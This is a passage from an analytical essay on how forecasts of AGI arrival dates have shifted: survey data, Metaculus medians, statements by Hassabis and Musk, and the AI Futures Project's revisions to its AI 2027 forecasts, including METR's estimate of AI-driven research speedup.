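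The closest evidence that openness helps is the finding about probabilities, which people saw before the outcome. A forecaster who says in advance how far she will move her date if nothing happens is being open in a similar way. It is less clear that an explanation helps when it comes only after a failure. Leland Jensen and Neal Chase explained every missed date, but the members of their Montana sect still stopped preparing.

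### From Wednesday's snow to a date decades away

An advance revision is like changing a snow forecast before the outcome is known. In the experiments, such changes reduced trust modestly or not at all. The experiments had no equivalent of a reset, because nobody issues a new snow forecast for Wednesday once Wednesday has passed. The closest comparison is a wrong forecast, which reduced trust more. Each forecast also changed only once, so the experiments can't show how people react when a source revises the date of one event five times.

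The students in the snow experiments saw many outcomes, so they could judge the forecasts by their results. People who follow forecasts of a rare event may see none for decades. McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, found in an experiment with inflation forecasts that people give too much weight to recent accuracy, especially after poor forecasts. A central bank can recover from poor forecasts because new inflation figures keep arriving. For someone who predicts AGI or an apocalypse, the most recent result may be a single expired date, with no later success to offset it. Errors probably reduce trust in such a source too, but we can't infer how much from the snow experiments.

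Burgeno and Joslyn also measured only how far students trusted the forecasts to help them decide, which they distinguish from trust in a source's intentions. A snow forecaster has no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but when a source that is selling something or demanding action moves a date, people may doubt its honesty as well as its skill. They may also hear of the change from someone less careful than the forecaster, as readers did in January 2026 when newspapers compared different kinds of date from the AI Futures Project.

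Changing advice may do more harm than changing a prediction. Burgeno and Joslyn cite a field study of Hurricane Katrina in which conflicting evacuation orders led some African Americans in New Orleans to take the storm less seriously and stay. A deadline for preventing a disaster is more like an evacuation order than a snow forecast, so a source that keeps extending the deadline may lose more of its audience than these experiments suggest.

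A survey in Japan measured how the general public reacted when a real predicted date failed. A widely shared prophecy, based on a manga artist's dream, held that a disaster would strike the country on 5 July 2025. Sakakibara and Ozono (2026), in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, questioned 318 adults two days before the date and again five days after it. They asked how close to 5 July a disaster would have to come for the prophecy to count as fulfilled. After the date had passed, people with stronger belief accepted a slightly wider window. In effect, they had begun to postpone the date themselves, without waiting for a new one. The shift was about a sixth of a step on a five-step scale that ran from the day itself to within a few years. Even these people were mostly doubters, since only five of the 318 rated their belief at 5 or more out of 7.

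People also remembered believing less than they had said at the time. Their average rating was 2.2 before the date, but afterwards they recalled it as 1.9. Anyone who measures the loss of trust only after a date has failed will therefore probably underestimate it.

This makes it harder to test the common worry that failed apocalyptic forecasts erode trust in later warnings. Sakakibara and Ozono cite a study conducted after a hoax message in Ghana warned of an imminent earthquake. Many of those who knew the message was false still said they would be willing to believe future earthquake predictions, whatever the source.

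## How have predicted dates for AGI moved?

Some predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier and others later. Surveyed AI researchers have given much earlier dates since 2022. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also moved his date earlier, while Elon Musk has moved his later. The crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus has moved in both directions. These sources define AGI differently, and the choice of definition often changes the date by more than the revisions do.

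### Is AI always twenty years away?

Several early dates predicted for human-level AI passed long ago. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool a questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

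People remember these predictions because they failed, so the predictions are a poor guide to what the field believed. Donald Michie surveyed 67 researchers in the 1970s, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on when advanced AI will arrive, describes them as "not especially optimistic" in its *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*.

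*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) started from 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-like cognitive ability. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years. But 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, and 13 of the other 33, put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made.

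Forecasters may choose dates about twenty years away because that is close enough to make their work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check during their careers. If they do this whatever year it is, the field's predicted date moves one year later every year, a slip rate of 1. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. The two rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

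A spreadsheet error also led Armstrong and Sotala to report that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, which many people took to mean that AI researchers know nothing special about timing. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they read as "is this person an expert?" probably recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or something else, such as a model. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

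The clustering around twenty years has held up better, but it is weaker than it first looked. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts describes removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries collected in a biased way, which left 65 predictions. Armstrong then recounted and found that 36% of them gave dates between 10 and 25 years ahead. His original count had found the same share in a band about two-thirds as wide, although AI Impacts also extracted the dates a little differently. The new band included 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI, but only 27% of those by other AI researchers.

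Showing that the predicted date stays about twenty years away also requires predictions made many years apart, but forecasters made most of the predictions in the data within twenty years of one another. The six made before 1980 all put AI less than the usual thirty years away. People who volunteer public predictions also tend to name dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys, perhaps because those with exciting views are keener to publish them. The data therefore suggest that people who make public predictions mildly prefer dates about twenty years away, but don't show that AI researchers in general have kept predicting AGI the same number of years away.

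### Surveys of AI researchers

The best evidence on researchers in general comes from four surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines will be able to do every job better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

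| Survey carried out | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| Mid-2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The latest figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report by Portfolio. The Portfolio report lists 2059 for the tasks question in 2022, the figure AI Impacts published before it cleaned the data again.

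In the survey's first six years, the predicted date for AI to do every task moved one year earlier. In the next two and a half, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved eighteen years earlier. The wording of the questions stayed nearly identical, so it doesn't explain the shift. In 2023 AI Impacts widened the survey from researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences to those who had published at six venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference. Different people answered each time, so the surveys show how predictions changed across the field, not how individuals revised theirs.

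Researchers changed their forecasts for specific tasks much less. For 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected in only about a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their views about how long it will take to reach AGI more than their views about the next steps toward it.

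Whether the dates moved earlier or later also depends on the percentile. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% dates moved earlier but the 10% dates moved later, so a newspaper that quoted the 10% date could accurately have reported a postponement.

Small changes in a question can shift the answer by more than any of these revisions. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. It asked the other half how likely this was by certain years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they average the two.

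In December 2024, respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every job 56 years after they could do every task, even though jobs consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. They suggest that thinking about particular jobs first may have made people more cautious, or that some respondents imagined employers adopting the machines, when the question was only about whether machines could do the work.

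The date 2042 is therefore not a reliable summary of what AI researchers believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and quoting a range, which in the 2023 data ran from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because the answers to both questions moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

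AI Impacts collected the newest figures in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Only about 10% of the people it invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

### The crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. Its definition of "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can pass a few tests, including a typed Turing test, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is a much lower bar than doing every task better than people. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) shows the current median forecast, and saved copies of the page show how it has moved.

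| Date of copy | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Undated, before December 2024 | October 2027 |
| 30 December 2024 | October 2026 |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 |

The median predicted date first moved earlier by a year, then later by almost two years. At another point before March 2025, it was 18 October 2025, according to Mantic's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* That date has passed.

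Between August 2025 and July 2026 the slip rate was about 1.5. The passage of time could account for all of it, even if the crowd had not lost faith in AI. In August 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance of AGI by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it fell before 26 July 2026. The median of the remaining probability was July 2029. The crowd's actual median that day was August 2028, almost a year earlier, so on balance it had probably become more hopeful about progress.

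This estimate is rough. If the probability assigned to each year fell in later years, as it usually does, waiting alone would have produced a date a few months before July 2029. A 25% chance within little more than four months is also hard to take at face value. Some of it may have come from old forecasts that nobody had updated, in which case waiting explains less of the delay.

The tests may also delay the official date. A bettor quoted on Mantic's page gave *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system requirement as reasons to bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025. An AI company has little reason to show that its best model can play a game from 1984, so the date could keep moving later even while AI improves quickly.

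Metaculus also asks about the "first general AI system", which, according to Longterm Wiki, has to pass a much harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. The predicted date in the undated copy was July 2032. The median later moved to June 2033, then back to October 2032 by July 2026. The net delay was about three months over at least a year and a half, a slip rate below 0.2. As with the fusion date that stayed at about 2040, this suggests the crowd became more optimistic.

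### Hassabis moves earlier

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. At Davos in January 2026, he said this included the ability to invent a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art. He also included physical skills.

| When he spoke | What he said | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years away | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years away | 2031–2036 |
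| About June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years away | 2028 or 2029 |

*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the January and June statements, and *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports the other two. The midpoint of Hassabis's predicted range moved about four years earlier in ten months, a slip rate of roughly −5. The shift may have been less steady than the table suggests. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Free Press Journal, 2026), the *Wall Street Journal* gave his earlier estimate for 2026 as three to five years, while other outlets reported longer ones.

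Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of AI companies' claims, presents the January and June statements as a contradiction. A forecaster may change his mind in five months, and the two ranges meet in 2031, but a change this large needs a reason. In December Hassabis thought AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, according to RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*. In April he still listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved. Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own, but doesn't report him saying that the missing pieces had been found.

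Hassabis also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. That is a reason to treat his shortest dates with some caution, although he could both believe them and want to alarm people. None of his dates in the table has expired, so all his changes are advance revisions.

### Musk moves later

Musk's AGI dates started out much earlier than Hassabis's. They also describe several different events.

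| When he spoke | What AI would do | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Be smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 |
| April 2024 | Exceed all humans combined | About 2029 |
| June 2026 | Exceed the sum of human intelligence | 2030 or 2031 |
| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | Outperform humans in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 |

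*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Musk from April 2024 and August 2026. *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity* (Ratnam, 2026) reports the June prediction, and *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports the September one.

Marcus says that Musk simply pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. On that reading, Musk reset an expired date and had a slip rate of about 0.8. But he also changed what he was predicting. The new prediction leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet, but requires superhuman performance at everything digital, which may be harder than being "smarter than any one human". Nobody agreed on a test for the first prediction, so it's hard to say which is harder to meet.

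His forecasts for AI smarter than humanity as a whole are easier to compare because the two versions describe nearly the same thing. In April 2024 he put it five years away, and in June 2026 he put it four or five years away. The date moved one to two years later in a little over two years, a slip rate of roughly 0.5 to 1. He replaced the 2029 date before it expired, unlike his date for AI smarter than any one person.

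By late 2026 Hassabis and Musk almost agreed. Hassabis had moved his date for AGI earlier, to 2028 or 2029. Musk had postponed his, and expected AI to outperform people in every field by the end of 2027 or 2028.

### Dates that were too late

Every expired date for AGI was too early, and this would be true even if forecasters had erred equally in both directions. A date that is too early fails as soon as it passes, but nobody can show that a date is too late until AGI arrives. In 2007, for example, Armstrong predicted AI for the year 2207. He says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by that date, but events have not yet proved it wrong.

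Forecasters can also predict dates that are too late for narrower milestones. In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

Broader checks don't show a strong bias either way. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened by the time ChatGPT appeared. It judged them "just right" overall but warned that deciding whether AI has reached a milestone is subjective. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found weak evidence that the Metaculus crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Both checks cover questions that resolve within a few years, and a forecaster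 who is good at those could still be far off about AGI.

### When the definition changes instead of the date

The last column of this table shows where a change of definition could account for some of the movement.

| Series | Period | Movement of the date | Slip rate | Same event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | −0.2 | Yes |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2022 to December 2024 | 2060 to 2042 | About −7 | Yes |
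| Metaculus, weakly general AI | December 2024 to July 2026 | October 2026 to August 2028 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Before December 2024 to July 2026 | July 2032 to October 2032 | Below 0.2 | Yes |
| Hassabis | December 2025 to October 2026 | Mid-2033 to early 2029 | About −5 | Probably |
| Musk, any one human | April 2024 to August 2026 | End of 2025 to end of 2027 | 0.8 | No |
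| Musk, all humans | April 2024 to June 2026 | 2029 to 2030 or 2031 | 0.5 to 1 | Nearly |

Predicted dates in the surveys and on the Metaculus question about weak AGI moved in opposite directions, but they don't contradict each other because they cover different periods. The latest survey took place in the same month as the first dated copy of the Metaculus page. Hassabis and forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier during 2026. We can't tell whether Metaculus forecasters followed Hassabis that autumn, because the last copy of the page is from July.

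Hassabis's entry is marked "probably" because the reports of his October interview mention only cognitive abilities. If he had dropped the physical skills he required in January, AGI as he defines it would be easier to reach, and the change in definition would explain part of the four-year advance. He has kept the rest of the definition, including the comparison with Einstein.

The biggest apparent revisions come from comparing sources that define AGI differently. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, whose answers appear in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). It defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. About 22% of the researchers said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years.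 The middle answer was "three to five years", or about 2029 to 2031. That is more than a decade earlier than the 2042 date from AI Impacts, but AI Impacts asked a different and much larger group about machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. Some researchers may also have changed their forecasts in the nearly two years between the polls.

A forecaster can also stop postponing AGI by deciding that it has arrived. In January 2026 an interviewer told Hassabis that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wished everyone could agree that AGI had "whooshed by" and move on to superintelligence. Hassabis answered that AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. If everyone did agree with Altman, people who had predicted AGI for 2025 could claim to have been right, and forecasters would start predicting dates for superintelligence instead.

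## What happened to the dates in AI 2027?

The dates behind *AI 2027* moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November 2026 its main forecasters again expected a decisive step in 2027, the year in the title. None of their predicted dates had passed by then, so every revision came before the date it replaced.

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones that are easy to confuse. The automated coder replaced a similar earlier milestone, the *superhuman coder*. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The project defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and *superintelligence* as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

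| Date of forecast | Author | Milestone | Statistic | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Mode | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median | 2030 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median | 2033 |
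| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | The project's model, with Lifland's settings | Automated coder | Output at median settings | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | The project's model, with Lifland's settings | Superintelligence | Output at median settings | July 2034 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median | Late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median | Early 2032 |
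| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | Median | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Median | End of 2028 |
| Before November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | Median | About 2030 |
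| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" | 2027 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | AGI | 35–65% chance | Before 2028 |

### A scenario set earlier than its authors' medians

When the team began drafting the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. When they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten explained that the story stayed in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and "because it would be annoying to change".

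Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 mainly because Lifland and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic persuaded him that an AI with excellent test scores would still have several gaps to close before it could do a programmer's whole job. He added that events, such as slower gains from the first and largest stage of training, had probably also shaped his intuitions.

The forecast that accompanied the scenario was more cautious than the scenario's title suggests. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave superhuman coders a substantial chance of arriving by 2027, assuming no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains.

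In previous years, both men had moved their dates much earlier. AI Futures Project estimates that in 2018 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2070, based on his statement that human-level AI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2040. By November 2020 his median was 2030. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Their later postponements reversed only a small part of that shift.

### The postponements of 2025

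In mid-2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal attacked the model behind the forecast. One version of it extrapolated the *time horizon*, a measure by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. The model gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, all the doublings together take

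*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = 10*D*

If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after fifty months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. titotal objected that the choice of curve therefore determined much of the forecast, and that there was little support for it in either the data or the theory.

The authors first replied that the critique did not overturn their main conclusion or shift their overall median much, and challenged others to build something better. They later conceded that the resulting corrections could plausibly move the median substantially, and apologised for changing the published forecast without announcing it. In July Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. He attributed this partly to corrections to the model and partly to "downlift", apparently a reference to new data from METR showing that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers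 down.

The next large change in the dates came almost entirely from a new method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. A significant part of the difference came from a more conservative assumption about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could automate coding completely.

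Lifland adjusted the model's output, placing the automated coder about a year and a half later and AGI a year and a half earlier. He thought the model made the last stretch to AGI too slow because it left out AI's effect on chip research and on the rest of the economy.

The model's website also displayed a date calculated by setting every uncertain input to its median. That date is neither a mode nor a median, and it can differ greatly from the median of the dates the model produces when the inputs vary. Suppose a project has two stages, and each independently takes one year (a 40% chance), two years (25%) or eight years (35%). The median for each stage is two years, which gives a total of four. But the chance of finishing both stages within four years is only 42%, and the true median is nine years. A story that gave each stage its most likely length would have the project finish in two years.

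### How a modest delay became a seven-year one

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his predicted date for the end of the world. In the Guardian's headline, a leading expert delayed AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relayed the Guardian's story and contrasted 2027 with a new horizon of 2034 for superintelligence. In Croatia, tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* relayed a similar story from the Independent.

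The 2027 and 2034 dates differ in almost every respect, so the seven years between them don't measure how far a single forecast moved. The 2027 date was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and the Romanian report gave it as the year for fully automated coding. The 2034 date was for superintelligence and came from the model with every input set to Lifland's median.

Besides the mixing up of mode and median, AI Futures Project complained about articles that presented Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view and reports that the authors had been confident about 2027. It admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or new modes prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default.

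The newspapers were still right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Both had a slip rate of more than three years per year elapsed, far more than nine uneventful months would normally justify.

The Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (一色, 2026) came closer on the size of the change. It compared the old model with the new one and reported a delay of about four years, within the project's own range. But it attributed the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, whereas the project had stressed its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research.

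### Earlier again in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four reasons, which mix data and judgement:

- METR had revised its test. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the measured trend became faster.
- METR had tested new models, including Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
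- The forecasters shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland), citing both the revised test and the new models.
- Kokotajlo lowered the bar. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks of three years with 80% reliability, and now thought one year would be enough, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's date moved earlier by roughly a year and a half, so on a simple exponential trend the lower requirement accounts for more than a third of the change. The share would probably be smaller in his actual forecasting model, where growth can speed up. A new AI model prompted him to lower the requirement, but this was a judgement, since nobody had measured what an automated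 coder needs.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the method more than the dates, which moved slightly earlier. The team was unhappy with the time horizon because it was unclear what length of task, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolated the growth of uplift minus 1. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess of 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 5 after eighteen months. The team also added a method that uses the companies' revenue.

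#### Grading the scenario

The authors also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later put it at about 75%. At 65%, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would take just over three years and arrive in May 2028. At 75%, it would arrive in December 2027.

A critic in Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65% average, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The critic acknowledged that the companies' revenue stood at 80% of the prediction, and someone from the scenario's side replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is a good answer about commercial success, but the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which was the furthest behind what was predicted.

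### METR's report and the return to 2027

METR then studied this directly by examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewing its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In findings published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible.

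The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

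Lifland and colleagues published their response five days later. They calculated that AI was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. By this measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November.

In December 2025, the team lengthened its forecast in large part because it had decided that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. But METR surprisingly estimated a large speedup while people were still in charge. If METR is right, the December revision moved the date in the wrong direction.

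The update then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its judgement about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
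| Extend the growth in uplift for each point of a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Most of them rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, so an error in either would shift several rows at once. The date in the last row moved later when the forecasters kept only runs that also had a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

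The new data in November was therefore mainly one estimate with a wide range. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven part would be about 1.2 if the true acceleration were 1.3, and about 2.4 if it were 3. The lower figure would have surprised few people. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

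METR gave its own reasons for doubt. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade and might not extend to "messy" ones. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Staff using the newest internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. It also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

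Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear to be moving fast. METR takes no payment for such work, but Anthropic supplied the data.

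### What the critics get right

Gary Marcus has called the scenario a work of fiction and compared it to a Netflix thriller. He also objects to its title and branding, and on this he has a strong case. The title uses a year earlier than the authors' own medians, so people could be expected to mistake it for the year the authors expected.

They reply that they stressed their uncertainty from the beginning, and they have since added a paragraph about it to the foreword. In his AXRP interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI adopts in the story, since any specific detail is unlikely. This is a reasonable defence of telling a detailed story, but it doesn't explain why they put a date in the title. The label "fiction" is less fair to the forecasts behind the scenario, which came with probabilities and conditions that can be checked against events.

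The co-authors also disagree with each other about the dates, though the title has only one year. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), co-author Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint to Marcus's. He thinks the November update went in the right direction but came months late. The companies had been describing rapid internal progress for some time, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. About six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Under the rule on foreseeable revisions that Carlsmith applied to his own estimates, anyone who thought METR would probably confirm the acceleration should have moved their forecast much of the way before the report came out.

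The November update partly concedes this. It calls the speedup "very unexpected" and looks for mistakes in the model, but doesn't firmly conclude what went wrong. It also doesn't accept that the team should have known sooner. In the team's defense, Anthropic had an interest in its own claims, and outsiders could see only released models. Zvi himself grants that those models alone were compatible with a single jump rather than a faster rate. But the 1.5 estimate was public by late September, so his criticism is fair for the weeks after that.

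He also warns against overreacting now. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

The best evidence against the return to 2027 comes from other companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their employees' real work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable figures.

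Naam and METR could both be right, because they studied different companies and different kinds of tasks. Progress may have doubled on problems with a clear answer while ordinary research work remained difficult for AI. But AI has to do the ordinary work too if it is to replace a company's researchers, so Naam's figures are more relevant to the milestone than benchmark scores are.

### What 2027 can settle

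The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, which shows that they do not simply push the date back as it approaches. They also published their reasons each time, so critics could find the assumption about research speed and see that it proved wrong.

Moving dates in both directions does not show that the team forecasts well, since someone who overreacted to every new model or report would do the same. The team moved its dates much later after rebuilding its model, then much earlier after one outside report, and at least one of those moves was probably too large.

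If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the mode from April 2025 will look impressive. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's January 2026 medians for AGI may prove years too late, and readers who trusted those revisions will have been worse off than readers who misread the title. If it doesn't arrive, the authors will have missed a forecast they called likely, though one such miss would not show that they were badly calibrated.

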